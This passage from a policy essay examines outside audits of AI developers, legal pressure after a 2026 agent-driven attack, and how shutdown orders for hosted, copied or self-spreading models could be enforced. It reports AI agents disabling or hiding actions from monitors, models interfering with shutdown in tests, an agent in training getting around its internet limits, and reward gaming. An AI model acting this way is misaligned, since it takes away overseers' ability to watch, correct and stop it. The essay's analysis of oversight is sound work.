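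To protect other trade secrets, the developer can run some of the analysis itself. It gives the examiners a mock version of the model and data to write their tests on, then runs those tests on the real model and data. At least one examiner should watch to confirm that the developer uses the right model and returns all of the results. Where people have to see secret documents, the parties could use a "clean team", as companies do in mergers. This is a small group that reads the confidential material but takes no part in decisions where having read it would create a conflict of interest.

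Redaction needs rules as well. OpenAI and METR mostly found wording that both accepted, but OpenAI had the final say. When the two sides are less cooperative, an independent mediator could decide whether a passage is a real trade secret or just embarrassing. The published report should always show where the developer has removed something.

Logs from a public chatbot contain customers' private conversations. METR largely avoided this problem because it studied OpenAI's own test runs. An examiner investigating misuse could write a search for the company to run, then read a random sample of the results with names and other identifying details removed. The sample has to be random because a company's own selection can leave out much of what matters, as METR's first set of transcripts showed.

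Developers also worry about delay. An agreement could give the examiners the 20 working days mentioned in the European code of practice, then let the developer launch the next day unless they had found a serious danger. The countdown should pause whenever the developer is late with something it owes the examiners. Otherwise, the developer could stall until the deadline passed. Computing speed matters too. OpenAI eventually let METR process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the original limit, so METR could do much more in a few days on site.

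Legal exposure is harder to negotiate away. If a federal agency promised not to fine a developer for flaws the developer disclosed, the promise would not bind a state attorney general or a customer who sues. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had disabled monitoring. A company's lawyers will consider that the next time its researchers want to publish something similar. Protecting developers from every likely plaintiff would require a statute, and lawmakers would have to make sure it did not deprive victims of compensation.

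A right to publish protects the examiner. The developer could have ten days to correct factual errors, after which the examiner would be free to publish its conclusions, what access it received and any requests the developer refused. If the refused requests were left out, readers could mistake a narrow audit for a thorough one.

### When the two sides cannot agree

The mildest response to a refusal is to draw a conclusion from it. Financial auditors who cannot get the evidence they need must say so, and may decline to give an opinion on the company's accounts. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to treat an unjustified refusal similarly, with arbitration for disputes. This works quickly and needs no court, but it has little effect on a developer whose customers don't read audit reports.

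Officials can also try to compel disclosure. OpenAI has not openly refused to cooperate with the American inquiries into its agents, so these mainly show what happens when officials want more than a company has volunteered. In September 2026, senators from both parties sent the company separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). One of them, Josh Hawley, asked 16 questions and set a deadline of 1 October (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). A senator's letter, unlike a congressional subpoena, does not legally oblige a company to answer. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, note that Democrats gain the power to issue subpoenas in both chambers on 3 January 2027.

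State attorneys general can issue their own subpoenas. A coalition of them had been asking OpenAI for documents since June, before the attack, according to Moon's *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the attack in September. He served a subpoena around the end of that month, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information.

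METR published its findings within about six weeks of the attack. Bonta sued on 16 November, 18 weeks after the attack ended. Even after the subpoena, he said the full extent of OpenAI's violations was unknown because of the company's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations". OpenAI replied that it had been open about the incident and that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

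A lawsuit may still uncover evidence that METR could not. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Bonta's office claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. To prove this, the state must show what OpenAI knew beforehand and how good its safeguards were. METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards. During discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, the state can ask for internal messages, question employees under oath and seek a court order to inspect computer systems. OpenAI can object to each request, so this could take months or years.

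Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has tried to get a court to require outside examination much sooner. According to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*, he asked for a temporary injunction barring OpenAI from continuing work on frontier models without third-party oversight. Such an order would make access a condition of continuing that work, which is much stronger pressure than a demand for documents. The judge would still have to decide what the overseer could see, probably with less technical help than a regulator would have.

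These delays strengthen a developer's position in the first weeks after an incident, when officials must decide whether to order a shutdown and may have only the evidence the company chooses to share. A regulator can reduce this advantage by agreeing on access before anything goes wrong, including which records the company must preserve and how soon investigators may arrive.

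## Whether a shutdown order can be carried out

Officials may have good evidence for a shutdown order that nobody can carry out. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point argues that AI runs on phones, laptops and data-centre networks, and that "you'd have to find all of it before you could shut it down." The phrase "kill switch" instead suggests a single button that turns a model off.

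Wilson's description fits models that people run on their own machines. But nearly all AI systems currently run in data centres, according to Mondaq. A developer can stop a model there, although doing so takes several separate steps. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off access to two models within about five hours of receiving the government's letter.

### Stopping a hosted model

The developer starts by blocking new requests. Each customer's request passes through servers that check the account and forward the text to a machine running the model. Engineers can set those servers to return an error or to send the request to an older model. This may take only minutes and ends most public use of the model.

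Agents are harder to stop cleanly. An agent works in a loop: the model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as a new request. Blocking requests to the model therefore halts the agent at its next step. But programs the agent has already started on other computers keep running, and passwords the agent has obtained still work. Someone has to end those programs and cancel those passwords separately. An agent stopped halfway through moving a company's records may also leave them disordered, and a person then has to fix them.

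In laboratory tests, some recent models have interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes after being explicitly told to allow the shutdown. Engineers should therefore put shutdown controls where the model has no permission to change them.

Some customers reach a model through a cloud company, as some of Anthropic's do through Amazon. If the cloud company controls that access, the developer must also get the cloud company to block requests and stop agents. Their contract should specify who can do this at night and on weekends.

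Blocking customers' access to a model doesn't stop the copies the developer runs itself. Staff may use these to write code, test safeguards or watch other models for misbehaviour. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Switching off a model that does this work could remove a defence just when the company needs it. A shutdown order might have to exempt one closely watched copy, or allow time to replace the model.

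A version of the model may also still be in training. Developers save copies of the weights as they go, so stopping a run loses only the work done since the last copy. An order limited to released models would not cover training, even though a model can affect the outside world while it is being trained. Reinforcement learning, for example, rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, some of which involve running code or using online tools.

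After a model stops running, its weights are still in storage. Deleting them would destroy evidence and make a mistaken shutdown permanent, but keeping them means someone could restart or steal the model. The developer could encrypt every copy, including backups, and give an independent party half of the key, so that neither could restart the model alone.

The hardest step is proving to the regulator that the model has stopped. Officials can check the public service by sending it a request. To know that no internal copy is running, they have to account for the developer's computers, and the developer's logs may be incomplete. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI told them it had repaired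 all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the repairs. To rely less on the developer's logs, a regulator can compare them with the cloud operator's records of which machines were busy.

### Copies outside the developer's control

None of these steps stops a copy that somebody else holds. Once a developer has published a model's weights, the effect of a shutdown order depends largely on the model's size. Most people would have to rent expensive chips to run a very large model, and cloud companies could refuse to host it. A small model can run on a laptop, so an order is unlikely to stop everyone from using it.

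A thief with stolen weights also needs chips to run the model, but has more reason to hide. Cloud companies could check their customers' identities and look for signs of the stolen model. The thief could then rent machines in a country where nobody checks.

When a model is held abroad, who controls the machines matters more than where they are. An American developer can stop its own model in a British data centre, so, as Mondaq points out, hosting a model in Britain does not protect British customers from an American shutdown. If a foreign developer refuses to stop a model, officials can ask its government for help or block access from their own country, though a block would not stop the model's agents from attacking computers there through other routes.

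Some customers run a model on their own machines under a contract with the developer. The developer can stop it remotely only if it can connect to those machines and the customer has not disabled the control. The developer could instead supply software that stops unless it receives new permission every day. That would work even if the customer disconnected the machines from the internet, but it would also stop the model during a long network failure, which a hospital might not accept.

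A system that had copied itself to many computers would be even harder to stop. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests tracing such a system through its network addresses. Cloud, banking and online work services could also verify their customers' identities to make it harder for the system to get money and computers. If the system had spread to many personal computers, the remaining ideas include shutting down parts of the electricity grid and disabling electronics with electromagnetic pulses. It is unclear whether even these would work, and they could do more damage than the AI system.

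Wilson's objection is therefore strong if an order comes after a model has spread, but much weaker if it comes before. California's November 2026 report similarly acknowledged, according to Al Bayan, that models already running on independent outside servers are difficult to disable.

### Cloud operators and controls in chips

If the developer refuses to stop a model or has lost control of it, the data-centre operator can close the developer's account, disconnect its machines from the network or cut their power. A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government order the shutdown of an AI system or of a data centre running one. The government would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone had compromised the system and that it was likely to harm people or cause large-scale disruption to critical infrastructure.

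A data centre operator knows which customer rents which machines, but it may not know which models are running on them. Cutting power to the whole building would also stop every other tenant's work, which might include a hospital's records system. The operator could target a single model if the developer had agreed beforehand to keep each model on an identified group of machines. When a developer owns its data centres, officials have no separate operator to turn to.

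Researchers have also proposed building controls into the chips, which might report their location or refuse to run large jobs without a fresh authorisation. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rated how ready each kind of control was in July 2025. It found no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or restricting chips through controls at the data centre. Location tracking and usage limits built into the chips got the lowest rating, meaning they lacked even working prototypes.

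The ratings are preliminary and cover only technology. A government may lack the laws or inspectors to use a measure that is technically ready. Even if controls inside chips worked, older chips without them could stay in use for years. Anyone who stole the authorisation keys could keep a dangerous model running or stop other people's chips.

### An international off switch

The same researchers, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), want governments to be able to stop far more than one company's model. MIRI is an American organisation that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the researchers define an "off switch" as the technical, legal and institutional means to halt all dangerous AI development and deployment worldwide, perhaps for decades. The US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries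 might control it. A halt could also be shorter or cover fewer activities.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and concludes that the only one without an unacceptable risk of catastrophe is to build an off switch and then probably use it for a long halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt dangerous advances while keeping current AI available. According to the MIRI Technical Governance Team, the treaty's main measures are limits on the scale of training and on certain kinds of research. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" to block training runs above a set amount of computing. The button would do little about a dangerous model already in service.

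| Proposal | What it would stop | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Pause Button | Training runs above a threshold | An agreed threshold and worldwide enforcement |
| Chip production moratorium, from *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* | Production of new advanced AI chips | Control of dozens of chip factories, which rival countries could check by satellite and through electricity use |
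| "Last-minute wake-up", from the same paper | Dangerous systems in an emergency, then large training runs | Emergency shutdown powers, worldwide monitoring of chips, and limits on research and on releasing capable models |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Large-scale training and some research | An international treaty and checks on compliance |

A worldwide off switch for AI would require finding secret projects in rival countries and distinguishing dangerous work from ordinary work on the same chips, neither of which is needed to stop one hosted model. MIRI's researchers accept that a worldwide halt would greatly expand governments' power over AI, but they argue that waiting would make even more intrusive measures necessary. In 2025 they cited forecasts that computing power suited to AI would grow tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030, which would leave far more hardware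 to track.

People who think extinction is unlikely will find the sacrifices too great. They could still support some of the groundwork, since chip records and data-centre inspections would also help a regulator check whether a single developer had obeyed a shutdown order.

### Developers' own pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped parts of their own work in 2026. Immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way to run code, then reviewed the other jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Other research and work on customer products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

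Restarting took much longer than stopping. On 18 August many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next major model, were still waiting for more secure environments. The largest training run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), and on 1 September the company was still holding back some small experimental runs.

By then OpenAI had a new procedure for stopping suspicious activity. If automated monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

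Stopping a training run on 20 September took much longer than 30 minutes. An agent in training got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the run did not stop automatically as expected, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. OpenAI described the incident as much less severe than some earlier ones, but an agent attacking another company could do a lot of damage in that time.

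OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, the company told reporters that it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again. During the pause, OpenAI had agents try to break out of its test environments, and it repaired the previously unknown flaws they found.

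OpenAI resumed training and internal use on 1 October after improvements to the monitoring and shutdown systems, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The 11-day figure appears to count from 20 September, when OpenAI had stopped only the affected run. It announced the wider pause around 25 September, so most of the work may have stopped for less than a week.

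Anthropic paused external hacking tests of its unreleased models after the incidents it disclosed in July, and briefly paused its internal ones. Both had resumed by 31 August, when Anthropic published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, the company also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the settings in which a model practises tasks. Most of this training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments were still off because staff had yet to review them by hand or finish improving the monitoring.

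In February, Anthropic also discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model was gaming its rewards, and restarted from a saved copy. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system around them.

These accounts come from the companies, which chose when to stop and what to leave running. They are good evidence that a developer can stop selected work while the rest continues. But none of the pauses is known to have cut customers off from a public model, and nobody outside the companies set a deadline. The June suspension is better evidence of how quickly a developer can obey an order it opposes.

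### When customers lose a model overnight

If a model were shut down, doctors at a hospital that used it to draft medical notes would have to type their own, and appointments would run late. If the hospital also used the model to sort patients' messages by urgency, a serious case might wait unread. A bank that used it to review suspicious payments might have to delay honest customers' payments or let more fraud through. A security team could lose the tool that sorts its alerts while attackers went on using models with public weights.

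The harm also depends on how long the outage lasts. Mondaq gives the example of an accountancy firm whose agent registers new clients and runs compliance checks on them. The firm might tolerate a few days without it, but weeks or months could be disastrous. The firm would probably get no compensation from the developer. Anthropic's standard terms let it suspend a service that the law prohibits, and they exclude liability for the consequences.

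Many customers are unprepared to stop even their own agents. ITPro cites a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, in which 79 percent of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. Kiteworks sells security products, so it has an interest in publicising the problem. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are likely to depend on the same frontier models and so would be at greater risk.

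A fallback model, such as Claude Opus 4.8 during the June suspension, can prevent much of the loss from a shutdown if the customer has tested it on real work. An older model is also less likely to face a shutdown order and often does the job just as well. Anadolu Agency reports that officials could use the AI Kill Switch Act to make developers move dependent services to an earlier version or a backup system.

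A backup model from another developer protects a customer if an order covers everything the first developer sells. The backup will respond differently to the same instructions, so the customer has to adjust its software beforehand. The second developer may also run short of computing power if thousands of customers switch at the same time. Hospitals and emergency services could reserve capacity in advance.

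Advance notice reduces the loss further. With an hour's warning, an agent can finish a payment and a hospital can call in more staff, but a criminal also gets another hour to use the model. Officials could block suspicious accounts and the most dangerous functions immediately, and give other customers an hour before the rest of the model goes offline.

Rehearsals would show whether these plans work. A developer could begin by blocking 1 percent of requests for ten minutes, after warning customers, and count how many switched to a fallback. Later drills could include cloud resellers, AI agents already in operation and the developer's own staff. Urgent medical services could stay out of the live drills until their fallbacks had passed a separate test. Regulators could time each step and use the results to set realistic deadlines for an actual shutdown order.

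### How preparation strengthens a threat

Customers' preparations also affect the bargaining. In the earlier example, a regulator got 40 from leaving a flawed model in service and only 30 from shutting it down, so the developer could expect it to back down. Suppose tested fallbacks raise the value of a shutdown to 35, because hospitals and banks lose less. If officials can also disable the flawed function and leave the rest of the model running, the value of acting might rise to 45. Acting would then be worth more than leaving the model alone, so the regulator's threat would be credible even though the flaw is no more dangerous.

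A mistaken shutdown also does less harm if it can be reversed. If engineers have kept the weights and settings and practised the restart, a false alarm might leave customers without service for an afternoon instead of a week. In the earlier decision rule, halving the loss from a full shutdown from 2 to 1 would also halve the probability of disaster above which shutting down is better than doing nothing, from 4 percent to 2 percent.

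Critics can fairly object that officials will order shutdowns more often if they are easy to reverse, so they will stop more models that would never have caused harm. Each mistake would do less damage, but frequent interruptions could still drive customers away from a developer that had done nothing wrong. Easily reversed shutdown orders therefore still need expiry dates and written findings.

Developers have reasons both to help with the preparation and not to. If customers can switch to a competitor within minutes, the developer can lose them more easily, and regulators have less reason to hesitate before ordering a shutdown. But a developer that has shown it can reliably switch off one function can argue more strongly against shutting down the whole model. Regulators may have to require drills that include the customers' fallbacks, since developers would otherwise probably rehearse only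 the partial shutdown.
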